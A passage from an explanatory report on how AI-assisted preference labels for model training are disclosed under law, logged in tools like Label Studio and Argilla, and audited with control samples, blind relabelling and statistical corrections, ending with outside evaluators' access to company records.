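Legal disclosure rules are broad, and most concern the sources of training data more than the judgments people make about it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering AI assistance. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must include "datasheets" that cover the data's provenance and labelling procedures. MLCommons cites this passage as a use for Croissant's RAI fields. A complete account of a labelling procedure ought to mention suggestions shown to raters, although the Act doesn't expressly require this. The documentation goes to regulators, so other users of the labels may never see it.

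The general-purpose models behind chatbots have separate rules, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Annex XI requires their developers to document the type and provenance of the data and how they obtained, selected and curated it, but it doesn't mention labelling. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. One section of the template covers synthetic data and the models that generated it. A developer could complete that section accurately without revealing that human raters had seen a model's suggestions.

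California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. For labelled data, they must describe the types of labels, and "pairwise preferences" seems to be a sufficient description. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, which the law defines as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Model-written answers fit that definition far better than a model's choice between two existing answers does, and a human label made with AI assistance fits it least.

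China regulates the labelling work more directly. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require developers to write clear labelling rules, train labellers, and check samples of labels for accuracy. A voluntary national standard on data annotation security, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025 and sets more detailed requirements. These rules can improve labels, and the checks may produce useful internal records, but good labelling practice does not by itself tell later users what the raters saw.

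### Which rows were assisted?

Even the fullest description of a dataset can leave this question open. In the earlier example, half of the 10,000 comparisons were assisted, and an experiment showed that the assistant's suggestions switched between 20% and 40% of the assisted labels. If the developers also documented everything about the assistant, a user could work out that the suggestions switched between 1,000 and 2,000 labels in the whole dataset, which is valuable for deciding whether to use the dataset at all.

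Knowing that half the rows are assisted is much less useful to someone who wants to train only on unassisted labels, because they can't tell which rows to remove. Sampling more rows doesn't help, because no row records whether its label was assisted.

A description of the whole dataset is enough when every row was treated the same way, for example when GPT-4 labelled everything or every rater saw a suggestion in the same form. It is also enough for a ban like HelpSteer3's, to the extent that raters obeyed it. The Skywork protocol is harder to document because raters decided for themselves when to consult a chatbot. Stating that raters could use chatbots doesn't show which comparisons they used them for.

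Some projects need little extra documentation to help users work out which labels were AI-assisted. If the developers introduced suggestions halfway through and each row has a date, the datasheet only needs to give the day of the change. In a combined dataset, a column naming each row's source can also help. Suppose one source has 10,000 rows, 10% of them assisted, and another has 30,000 rows, 60% of them assisted. With the source column, a user can keep the rows from the first source and treat those from the second with more caution. Without it, the user knows only that 19,000 of the 40,000 rows, or 47.5%, are assisted.

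Dates and source names don't distinguish between rows in the same batch. If raters in one batch saw different suggestions, or chose when to ask for help, the developers need to record this for each label.

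## Logging how each label was made

Croissant 1.1 records a dataset's lineage using a vocabulary that also works for a single label. The vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) gives a general model for recording how people, organisations and processes produced or influenced a piece of data.

The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a paragraph or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. Among the relations that connect these types, "usage" means that an activity began to use an entity, and "generation" means that it finished producing a new one. "Derivation" links a new entity to an older one that affected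 it, and "attribution" links an entity to the agent responsible for it.

### One assisted comparison in PROV

When a rater sees a note recommending answer A and clicks A, the entities are the pair of answers, the note, the guidelines and the finished label. The activities are writing the note and comparing the answers. The agents are the rater, the assistant and the data company that employs the rater.

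| Relation | In this comparison | Can a log supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Comparing used the two answers and the note | Yes, though the rater may not have read the note |
| Generation | Comparing produced the label "A" | Yes |
| Attribution | The label belongs to the rater, the note to the assistant | Yes, if raters don't share accounts |
| Association | The rater did the comparing, with the guidelines as the plan | Yes |
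| Delegation | The rater acted on behalf of the data company | Yes, from the contract |
| Derivation | The label came partly from the note | Only if the software copied it |

The last row is difficult because, as W3C warns, an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. Its example is a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. W3C deliberately doesn't specify in its model how to decide whether a derivation took place.

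Usage corresponds to exposure, while derivation is closer to influence but doesn't match it exactly. If the interface pre-fills "A" and the rater just presses "submit", the label is a copy of the suggestion. It therefore derives from the suggestion in PROV's sense, even if the rater would have picked A anyway. A project should log usage every time, log derivation only where the software copied something, and not present either as proof of influence.

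PROV also lets a set of provenance statements, called a bundle, be an entity with its own provenance. If a data company and an auditor give different accounts of the same label, a project can keep both and attribute each to its source. The Python library prov implements the model. But the model is general, so it has no ready-made field for a suggestion's wording or how it appeared on screen, and the labeling tool has to supply those details.

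### What Label Studio stores

Label Studio, an open-source labeling tool from HumanSignal, exports finished work as structured text with one entry per item. According to HumanSignal's *Label Studio Task Format*, each entry holds the item, the annotations people made and the predictions models made. Label Studio's *Create annotation*, which explains how software can add labels, lists further fields.

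| Field | Contents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Each model's output, with its version and a score | Whether the rater saw it |
| Completed by | The rater's user number | Who that is, for anyone outside the project |
| Lead time | Seconds spent on the item | How the rater divided that time |
| Drafts | Unfinished versions | Absent unless the project exports a snapshot |
| Reviews | Who checked the label and whether they accepted it | Enterprise edition only |
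| Parent prediction | The prediction that the annotation started from | How much the rater changed |
| Last action | The latest step, such as "submitted" or "fixed and accepted" | All the earlier steps |

A prediction in a Label Studio export shows that a model produced an output for the item. Whether the rater saw that output depends on a project setting described in HumanSignal's *Import pre-annotated data into Label Studio*. When the setting is on, Label Studio copies the prediction into each new annotation, so the rater starts from a filled-in answer. The documented export fields don't include this setting, so the project team has to keep a separate record of when it was on.

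When a Label Studio annotation starts from a prediction, each result keeps its ID from that prediction. If a model's suggestion of A and the rater's answer of B have the same ID, the rater changed a filled-in A to B. Different IDs are weaker evidence that the rater did not start from a filled-in answer, because a rater may delete that answer and start again, which produces a new ID.

The IDs can also be ambiguous. In HumanSignal's example, predictions from "model 1" and "model 2" share an ID, so a match wouldn't show which model's suggestion the rater started from, but the parent prediction field would.

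The "last action" field keeps only the most recent step, so an annotation that began as a copied prediction will read "submitted" once the rater submits it. A fuller history records every import, submission, update and review, along with who did it and when they started. But Label Studio's *List all annotation history items for annotation* notes that the free edition doesn't provide it through this interface.

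Software that adds labels can also supply the rater's user number and the lead time. Someone careless or dishonest could therefore use a script to enter model output under a rater's number with a plausible lead time, such as 40 seconds. The creation time is safer evidence because Label Studio sets it itself.

#### The "origin" value

Some exports attach a value called "origin" to each result, which appears to record how the label was made. The value is "manual" in a published Label Studio example and "prediction" in one from Oracle's *Label Studio Integration*. HumanSignal's list of export fields doesn't define "origin", so anyone planning to rely on it should first test what happens to the value when a rater edits a suggestion.

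An example from Oracle shows how the origin value can mislead. Oracle is closing its labeling service and offers a script that converts existing work to Label Studio's format. In the example, tags marking names in four sentences are annotations in the old format but predictions in the new import file. The export file lists user 4 as having completed all four annotations in zero seconds, with the origin "prediction" and the model version "undefined". All four were created within 0.2 milliseconds of each other, so a program clearly wrote them.

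An analyst who goes by the user number would count these as human annotations, which would be wrong if a model had tagged the sentences in the old service. One who goes by the origin would discard them as a model's work, and would lose human judgments if people had done the tagging. The export doesn't show whether people or a model tagged them.

### Argilla's separate suggestions and responses

Argilla, another open-source tool, stores the model's output as a suggestion (*rg.Suggestion*) and the rater's answer as a response (*rg.Response*). A suggestion has a value and, optionally, a score, the name of whatever made it, and a type, which is "model" or "human". A response has a value, a user ID and a status of draft, submitted or discarded. For the crashing program, the record might hold a suggestion of A from a named model with a score of 0.9 and a submitted response of B from rater 17.

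This makes it easy to count how often raters disagree with the model, and a rater's answer never overwrites the suggestion. However, neither object has a documented field for when the suggestion appeared on screen. A project can also add suggestions to existing records, so a suggestion stored alongside a response may be newer than the response.

Argilla's separation of suggestions from responses also depends on column names. It loads a column called "label" as a suggestion and one called "label.response" as a response, so anyone who imports old GPT-4 labels under the second name stores them as a user's answers.

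Commercial tools can log events as they happen. Encord, for example, writes an entry whenever someone draws or modifies an object on an image, and the entry for a new object includes its coordinates. The same approach suits preference labels, provided the tool also logs each time a suggestion appears.

### A minimal record

An assisted preference label needs only about ten fields. Besides IDs for the pair and the rater, they are:

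| Field | What it allows an analyst to do |
|---|---|
| Assistant and version | Separate labels made with different assistants |
| Exact output | Check whether the assistant was right |
| Form and time of display | Tell a verdict from evidence, and rule out suggestions that came too late |
| First choice, if taken before display | See whether the rater changed sides |
| Final choice | Know what the rater submitted, before any merging |
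| Edits | See who changed what, including reviewers |
| Time before and after display | See how long the rater spent on the suggestion |
| Guideline version | Separate new instructions from new habits |
| Chance of assistance | Compare assisted and unassisted labels fairly |

The record for each label should name the exact model the rater used. The Skywork raters could use GPT-4o, OpenAI's o-series, and several versions of Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, so a note that a rater "used a chatbot" could refer to any of more than ten models. The record should also store the model's output, because running the same model again may produce a different answer, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone checks.

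**Display.** The *form* of the display includes the steps needed to disagree with the AI. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated tool for psychologists, accepting the AI's recommendation takes one click, while overriding it takes an extra confirmation. Agreement there is weaker evidence that the user was convinced than agreement in a tool where both take one click. If the rater saw no suggestion, the record should contain "none shown", because a blank could also mean that the logging failed.

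*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, asked participants to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, to make sure they read the advice. A labeling project could ask a similar question on a few items.

**First choice and time.** The same experiment recorded each participant's prediction and confidence, showed the AI's advice, then recorded both again. Comparing the two answers directly measures revision. Time before and after the advice should also be logged separately. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), where people diagnosed illnesses with a talking AI, final decisions took 2.7 seconds on average when the AI confirmed the first answer and 6.0 seconds when the AI contradicted it. If raters had already spent 50 seconds reading, the totals would be 52.7 and 56.0 seconds, and ordinary variation could easily hide the difference.

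Liu and colleagues wrote different guidelines for different tasks, and for objective and controversial questions. If a project tells its raters in June to stop rewarding long answers, its May and June labels will differ regardless of what the AI assistant does.

**Chance of assistance.** If some items were more likely to get help than others, the log needs each item's chance of assistance, not just a yes-or-no field for random assignment. Suppose a project has 100 easy and 100 hard comparisons, and randomly selects 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones for assistance. As in the earlier example, raters match the suggestion on easy items 95% of the time with or without help. On hard items, they match it 25% of the time without help and 65% with it.

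Of the 100 assisted labels, 71 match (52 hard and 19 easy). Of the 100 unassisted labels, 81 match (5 hard and 76 easy). The suggestions raise the matching rate by 20 points, although these totals make them appear to lower it by 10.

If the log records each item's chance of getting its condition, the analyst can correct this by weighting each label by 1 divided by that chance. An assisted hard label then counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, and an assisted easy label as 1/0.2, or 5. This gives the correct rates of 80% for assisted labels and 60% for unassisted labels.

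### One record from start to finish

The crashing program is item 4117. Before rater R17 opens it, the system assigns it to assistance with 80% probability, and the assistant writes a note. At 10:02:00 the interface shows the user's question and both answers. At 10:02:48 the rater marks B as slightly better. One second later a side panel opens with the assistant's note: "Answer A is better. The fix in answer B still fails when the list is empty." The rater rereads B, switches to A, rewrites the justification and submits at 10:04:05.

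| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Pair and rater | 4117, with A on the left; R17 |
| Assistant and version | The model's name and dated version |
| Exact output | The full text of the note |
| Form and time of display | Verdict with a reason, in a side panel, nothing filled in; 10:02:49 |
| First choice | B, slightly better; 10:02:48 |
| Final choice | A, slightly better; 10:04:05 |
| Edits | Choice reversed and justification rewritten, both by R17 |
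| Time before and after display | 48 seconds and 76 seconds |
| Guideline version | 3 |
| Chance of assistance | 80% |

In PROV terms, the record now has two activities. The first ended before the note appeared, so this note can't have affected the first choice. The final choice is a revision of the first. The record is strong evidence that the note changed the label. It also preserves the note's claim about the empty list, so a programmer can test that claim years later. It doesn't show whether R17 checked the claim or simply gave in.

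*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected preference labels in much this way. Its 599 raters compared pairs of emails and other actions by AI agents that handle private information. Each rater first submitted a preference and a written explanation. The interface then showed an AI summary of which details appeared in which version, with a notice that the summary might be wrong and that raters were welcome to disagree. Raters could then revise their answers. The summary did not indicate which details were private.

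The researchers kept all 3,516 usable annotations on the 1,350 pairs instead of reducing each pair to one verdict. They also showed the raters' explanations to the model that scored new answers during training. This use gives developers a practical reason to keep detailed records.

Even so, a log that starts when the rater opens the pair would miss the AI filtering that came first here. A pair reached the raters only if at least two of three AI judges had agreed on which version was better.

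### Where the trail breaks

A labeling tool can log only what happens inside it, so "none shown" means that the tool showed the annotator no AI assistance. The annotator may still have used AI outside the tool.

Merging does more damage because it happens to every label. Suppose three assisted raters choose A and two unassisted raters choose B. The majority label is A, but it can't be classed as assisted or unassisted, because those terms describe one person's judgment. An analyst with all five rows can see that the vote split by whether raters had assistance. If the project keeps only the majority label, the analyst can't recover that pattern.

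Filters remove whole rows as well as details within them. If 80 of 100 assisted labels match the suggestion and a filter discards half of the 20 that don't, the matching rate among the remaining labels rises from 80% to 89%, although no rater did anything differently. A project should keep the discarded rows, or at least count them and record the filter's rule. A reviewer or program that reverses a label should add a new entry that points to the old one instead of overwriting it.

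Exporting only the chosen and rejected answers then drops every field in the record. Adding one column with the record's ID would fix this by letting anyone with access to the log look up the record for each row.

Without such a column, people have to reconstruct the history from the text. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 1.45 million training problems with checkable answers, most of which had passed through several rounds of filtering, rewriting and merging. They computed a short code from each prompt and looked for the earliest dataset containing the same code. They then matched reworded prompts by similarity and checked those matches by hand. They traced more than 99% of the problems to 20 original sources.

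The method should also work on preference pairs, since their text usually stays intact when copied. But it could only identify the dataset that a pair came from. It could not recover the note on R17's screen, because the note was never part of the pair.

A buyer of labels from a data company may be unable to trace how they were made, even if the seller logged everything, because the buyer may receive only the finished rows. Label Studio's user numbers, for instance, identify people only through a user list in the seller's installation. A buyer who wants the records needs to require them in the contract before work starts, along with a code for each rater that stays the same across deliveries.

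### What logging costs

Storing these records costs almost nothing. A record with a long note takes about 5 kilobytes, so 200,000 labels, roughly what five raters would produce on 40,000 comparisons, take one gigabyte. Saving a minute of low-quality screen video for each label would take about 1.5 terabytes. That is also affordable, but the video would reveal a lot about the workers while adding very little information about the labels.

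Privacy is a more serious concern. Prompts can contain users' personal details, and an assistant's note may repeat them, which creates another copy to protect. Logs can also identify raters and reviewers. Label Studio's review records include each reviewer's full name and email address, so publishing a raw export would reveal them. Replacing raters' names with random codes and storing the key separately keeps nearly all of the data's analytical value.

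Supervisors who see the log may also use it to manage raters by setting targets for seconds per label. In *What's the Difference?*, decisions took more than twice as long when the AI disagreed with the person, so raters on a tight target would learn that agreeing with the assistant makes them look efficient. That would encourage the over-reliance the log was supposed to measure. Keeping timing data away from whoever decides pay and dismissals would help, and so would telling raters what the project logs.

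Asking people for a first choice before they see the AI's answer has a drawback, because it changes how they respond to the AI. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's conclusions from the start, while others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. The second group took no longer overall, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

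That also has a drawback, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists and they ignored some of its good advice. The study is small, and earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results on whether the order matters. People also don't always keep their first answer. In *What's the Difference?*, participants changed their diagnosis in 23.5% of trials, almost always after the AI had contradicted them.

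Asking for a first choice on every item may therefore make the labels better or worse. A sensible compromise is to ask on a random tenth of the items and record which ones. The rest follow the ordinary workflow, so comparing the two groups shows how much asking changes the labels.

### What a signature proves

Tamper-evident signatures address the suspicion that a log's owner has edited it. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole record, and changing one letter gives a different hash. The project then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If each record also contains the previous record's hash, nobody can remove record 4117 unnoticed, because the hash stored in record 4118 would no longer match the record before it.

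The owner of the key could still rebuild the whole chain. The project can prevent this by depositing the latest hash with an outside party every day. An auditor then knows that the earlier records existed by that date and that nobody has altered or removed any since.

Deletion becomes harder, though, because removing personal data from a signed record breaks the chain. The project should therefore keep names and contact details outside the signed part from the beginning, in case R17 later asks to have them erased.

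A valid signature proves that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but not that the record was true when the software wrote it. It can't show who was sitting at R17's computer, whether a phone lay next to the keyboard, or whether some labels never entered the log. If Oracle signed its example export today, readers still couldn't tell from the signature whether a person or a model had chosen the tags.

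## Auditing labels whose origin is mixed

A complete, signed log lets an auditor trust the records, but the auditor usually has to judge the labels too. A developer may claim that the labels measure what the guidelines name, that people exercised judgment in giving them, and that the quality figures are real. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, raters may think hard but reward length when the guidelines ask for correctness, so their labels measure the wrong thing. A rater who copies an accurate chatbot produces correct labels without exercising any judgment. Harvey and colleagues call this second fault one of "identity": if a task exists to collect human preferences, a label from an AI is faulty because of who made it, regardless of its content.

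### Why the usual checks fail

Most projects measure quality by how often raters agree. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly knew that high agreement doesn't imply correct labels, but they aimed for it anyway because outsiders expect it. Agreement is evidence only that a measurement can be repeated, and showing raters the same suggestion can be enough to raise agreement.

In the running example, raters match the suggestion 60% of the time alone and 80% with assistance. Suppose the assistant recommends A and B equally often and nothing else links the raters' choices. Two unassisted raters then agree 52% of the time, because both match the suggestion in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and neither does in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Two assisted raters agree 68% of the time. The arithmetic is the same whether the suggestions are right or wrong. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that adjusts for chance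 agreement, also rises, from 0.04 to 0.36, because its adjustment is based only on how often each rater picks A or B overall and doesn't account for the shared suggestion.

Agreement between the labels and the assistant is circular if raters saw the assistant's output first. This circularity inflated GPT-4's tagging scores in the Covid-19 experiment. More generally, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) points out that agreement with human labels supports an AI judge only if those labels are sound, and that researchers often collect them with vague criteria and inconsistent instructions.

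Many projects also mix in test items with known answers. If the assistant is right on 18 of 20 test items, a rater who copies it scores 90% and passes, while a careful rater who works alone and gets 17 right scores 85%. Such a test catches copying only if it includes enough items that the assistant gets wrong. Harvey and colleagues heard a related complaint from two interviewees, who said that test items systematically miss faults in the real work when they don't represent it.

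Nearly all of their interviewees also read some of the labels to check whether they looked right. An auditor who does this with the assistant's note on the screen is also rating with AI assistance.

### An unassisted control sample

The most direct check is a randomised comparison with an unassisted control sample, like the one that produced the 60% and 80% in the running example. Before labeling starts, software randomly assigns some items to raters who get no assistance but have the same guidelines and pay as everyone else. The log records the assistant's suggestions for those items, but the raters don't see them.

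How many labels this takes depends on the size of the shift. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

Here p0 and p1 are the unassisted and assisted rates of matching. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the assumed size. For a shift from 60% to 80%, the square bracket is 0.40 and the divisor 0.04, so n is about 7.84 × 10, or roughly 80 labels. Smaller shifts need far more:

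| Assisted rate, if the unassisted rate is 60% | Labels needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80 |
| 70% | 350 |
| 65% | 1,470 |
| 62% | 9,300 |

A developer who finds no significant difference with 80 labels per group therefore can't claim that the assistant has no effect. A two-point shift isn't trivial, since it means that suggestions switched at least 20,000 labels in a dataset of a million assisted ones.

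The formula also assumes that labels are independent, which they aren't if the project randomises whole raters to avoid carry-over, because one rater's labels tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so the 80 labels become about 280 and the 9,300 become about 32,000.

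Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since the true correlation among preference raters is unknown.

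If secret chatbot use raises the unassisted rate to 65%, as in the earlier example, the auditor needs about 135 labels per group instead of 80, and will still underestimate the shift. A supervised room is therefore most worth its cost in this part of a project.

### Blind relabelling

The auditor of an existing dataset can ask new raters to judge a random sample of finished items without seeing the original label, the justification or the assistant's output, since it is too late to draw a control sample. The software should also randomize which answer appears on the left.

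Disagreement with the old labels is weak evidence by itself. Wu's new raters agreed with only 56.1% of the labels in Anthropic's older dataset, so the auditor needs a baseline, which can come from relabelling both assisted and unassisted items. If new raters agreed with 74% of the unassisted labels and 66% of the assisted ones, for example, about 510 labels of each kind would be enough to detect the gap. But if the original raters chose when to ask for help, part of the gap may arise because they asked for it on harder items.

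Even a fair comparison can't show whether the original raters followed bad advice or benefited from good advice. To find out, specialists can look at the items where the labels differ, again without knowing who gave each label.

A variant is to return items to their original rater after a delay, without the assistant's suggestion. A rater who reverses many more assisted labels than unassisted ones probably relied on the assistant. This kind of check is rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting whether raters agreed with their own earlier labels. There is no accepted rule for how long to wait, and a rater's understanding of the task may change in the meantime.

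### Separate results for right and wrong suggestions

An assistant can improve the overall accuracy of labels while making raters worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose the assistant is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and unassisted raters are right 75% of the time whether or not the assistant is. Assisted raters are right on 90% of the 900 items and 45% of the other 100. Their overall accuracy rises to 85.5%, but they correctly label only 45 of the 100 items the assistant gets wrong, compared with 75 for unassisted raters.

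That trade is good for someone who just wants accurate labels, but bad for someone who plans to use them to evaluate the assistant or a model like it, because the labels are now least reliable where that model makes mistakes. An audit should report both figures.

To split the items this way, the auditor needs reference answers that the assistant didn't influence, such as results from running the code or judgments from experts who haven't seen the assistant's output. If no such answers exist, as with many questions of taste, the auditor can report how far assisted labels moved from the unassisted majority, but can't call that movement an error.

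Wrong suggestions are also scarce. If the assistant errs 10% of the time, a group needs about 400 items to include 40 wrong suggestions, which is about how many it takes to detect a drop in accuracy from 75% to 45%. Detecting a drop from 75% to 65% takes about 3,250 items per group.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

An auditor can get around this scarcity by planting errors. The auditor picks items with a settled answer and writes a wrong suggestion for each. The software shows these suggestions to some raters during their normal work, while others judge the same items without a suggestion. If 30% of unassisted raters and 55% of assisted raters get such items wrong, over-reliance raises the error rate by 25 percentage points, and about 60 labels per group are enough to detect that difference. The project then removes or replaces these labels so the planted errors don't end up in the training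 data.

The planted errors need to resemble the assistant's real ones. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught most mistyped digits but missed most conceptual errors, so an auditor who planted only typing mistakes would overestimate how alert raters were.

This test describes a project much better than it describes an individual rater. Suppose raters who don't rely on the assistant each see five planted errors and have a 30% chance of getting each one wrong. About 16% of them will fail at least three of the five, and dismissing everyone with three or more failures would punish these raters for bad luck.

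The ethical problem is that the project deceives people through a tool it told them to use. They may waste time checking a false claim, believe it afterwards, or stop trusting good suggestions. A false claim about medicine or safety could also cause harm outside the project. If pay depends on accuracy, people also lose pay for errors the project planted. Harvey and colleagues object to withholding pay from raters for low agreement when the task itself is unclear, and withholding it over a planted error is even harder to defend.

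A reasonable minimum is to tell raters beforehand that a few suggestions will be deliberately wrong, keep the results out of decisions about pay and dismissal, and show raters the correct answers at the end. An ethics reviewer should approve the plan. Telling raters beforehand may make them more careful than usual, and the test would then underestimate their over-reliance. This effect is probably small, since Jain and colleagues' raters over-relied on the AI despite repeated warnings that it made mistakes. It is better still to reuse errors the assistant made on earlier items, because raters then see only mistakes they could have seen in their ordinary work. Knowingly showing them an error still calls for disclosure.

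Each check depends on particular entries in the annotation log:

| Check | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| Unassisted control sample | Each item's chance of assistance, the hidden suggestion, and a lasting code for each rater |
| Blind relabelling | Whether the original label was assisted, the guideline version, and a record ID on each row |
| Separate results | The assistant's version and exact output |
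| Deliberately wrong suggestions | The planted text, a mark that it was planted, and what happened to the label afterwards |

### Correcting an estimate

If assistance has shifted the labels, an auditor can estimate what unassisted raters would have said without relabelling everything. Suppose a company asks raters to compare answers from its new model, A, with answers from its old one, B, and 62% of 10,000 assisted labels favour A. The auditor draws another 500 items at random from the same pool. One rater labels each item with assistance and a different rater labels it without. On these 500, the assisted labels favour A 61% of the time and the unassisted labels 55%. Assistance added 6 points, so the corrected figure is

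62 − (61 − 55) = 56%.

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine predictions but few trusted measurements. They note that survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages. Here, the assisted labels serve as the predictions and the unassisted labels as the trusted measurements. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* to a similar case, in which an AI judge picks the better of two answers and people check a sample.

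#### How precise is the 56%?

The 95% confidence interval is

56% ± 1.96 × √(V1/500 + V2/10,000),

where V1 is the variance of the difference between an item's two labels and V2 is the variance of the assisted labels. Suppose the two labels differ on 100 of the 500 items. On 65 of those only the assisted rater chose A, and on 35 only the unassisted rater did, which gives the net difference of 30 items, or 6%. The interval is then 56% ± 4.0 points. The 500 unassisted labels alone would give 55% ± 4.4, so the 10,000 assisted labels have added surprisingly little.

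They can even make the corrected estimate less precise than the 500 unassisted labels alone. This happens once the paired labels differ on more than about 24% of items, and preference raters often disagree more than that. At the 44% implied by Wu's result, the margin of error grows to 5.9 points.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the large sample an adjustable weight λ, so the estimate here becomes 55 + λ × (62 − 61). A weight of 1 gives the 56% from before, and a weight of 0 leaves out the 10,000 assisted labels. The best weight depends on how well the assisted labels predict the unassisted ones. If the pairs differ on 20% of items, the best weight is about 0.58 and the estimate is 55.6% ± 3.5. If they differ on 44%, the best weight is only about 0.10. Chen and colleagues prove that for labels with two possible values, no comparable method does better in large samples. They also prove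 that this method beats the older Rogan–Gladen estimator, which corrects for the labeller's error rates and would give 56.7% here.

#### What the correction assumes

The auditor must choose the 500 items at random. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction removes bias because the small and the large sample estimate the same population average. If the auditor instead picked the 500 hardest comparisons and found a gap of 15 points, subtracting 15 from 62 would give 47%, which would wrongly suggest that most people prefer the old model. For the same reason, the guidelines, the assistant's version and the pool of raters must match across the two samples. The interval treats items as independent, so it is too narrow if only a few raters produced the 500 pairs.

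The correction also treats unassisted judgment as the target, which is right if the company wants to know what people prefer. But if the company wants to know which answer contains fewer errors, and the assistant helped raters find errors, the corrected figure may well be further from the truth than the original 62%.

### Testing other labeling conditions

An AI assistant is only one of the working conditions that can change labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for another, stress. They hypothesize that raters who spend long periods with distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. They have no direct evidence that this has happened to preference raters. Most of what is known about psychological strain in this line of work comes from content moderation and safety labeling.

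Their starting point also applies to assistance. If a share f of labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes their choices by δ on average, the dataset shifts by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 points, the dataset shifts by 3 points. If half of the labels in the running example were assisted, it would shift by 10 points. This shift doesn't average out as random errors do, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it. Comparing a reward model with held-out labels from the same raters won't reveal it.

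Projects rarely record raters' stress, so the framework relies on data they might have stored anyway. These include the share of disturbing prompts in a rater's recent work, the length of sessions and breaks, and sudden changes in the labels around a new guideline or model version. The hypothesis loses support if the labels stay stable once the auditor has controlled for topic, guidelines and model version.

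Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and say who can test them. The first is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure, which can only be tested with rater-level data that only companies have. The other four concern the finished models. One is that affected models comfort people more and redirect them to advice less, specifically when the prompt involves distress.

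Anyone can run that part. The protocol uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers per prompt. Software then measures features such as how early an answer offers comfort. A categorical feature counts only if automated and independent labels agree with a kappa above 0.6. The main test succeeds only if the difference between distress and neutral prompts varies across models, with an effect size above 0.3 that stays significant after correction for multiple tests.

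The planned pilot will generate 3,000 answers in a single run to compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. It can test the measuring instrument but not the hypothesis. One stage learned from GPT-4o's preference judgments, so the pattern could have come from an AI judge rather than a stressed rater. It could also have arisen because developers wanted a warmer model.

The framework, then, offers no evidence about stress yet, but it is a very good way to plan an audit, mainly because it fixes the predictions, the thresholds and the results that would count against the hypothesis before anyone collects data. Auditors could do the same for AI assistance. They might predict that raters match suggestions more often as they get used to the assistant, that the rate falls whenever the assistant is offline, and that it jumps when a new version arrives. Dated records with rater codes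 and the hidden suggestions would be enough to test these predictions.

### Can outside evaluators see the records?

These checks need access to annotation logs, which the largest AI companies keep private. In autumn 2026 two of these companies began to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, was getting "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes some of the terms, under which six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

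That may or may not include label records, depending on what the risk teams can open. The terms quoted there don't specify whether it does. METR's first results concerned the speed of AI research inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. So even if METR examined preference labels, the public might learn its conclusion but little of the evidence.

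OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the needs of each evaluation. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, "training and evaluation data", monitoring systems and technical documentation.

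Preference labels are training data in the ordinary sense, so the list could cover the finished rows, but it doesn't mention raters or annotation logs. OpenAI may not have some of those logs, since data companies such as Mercor manage many of the raters.

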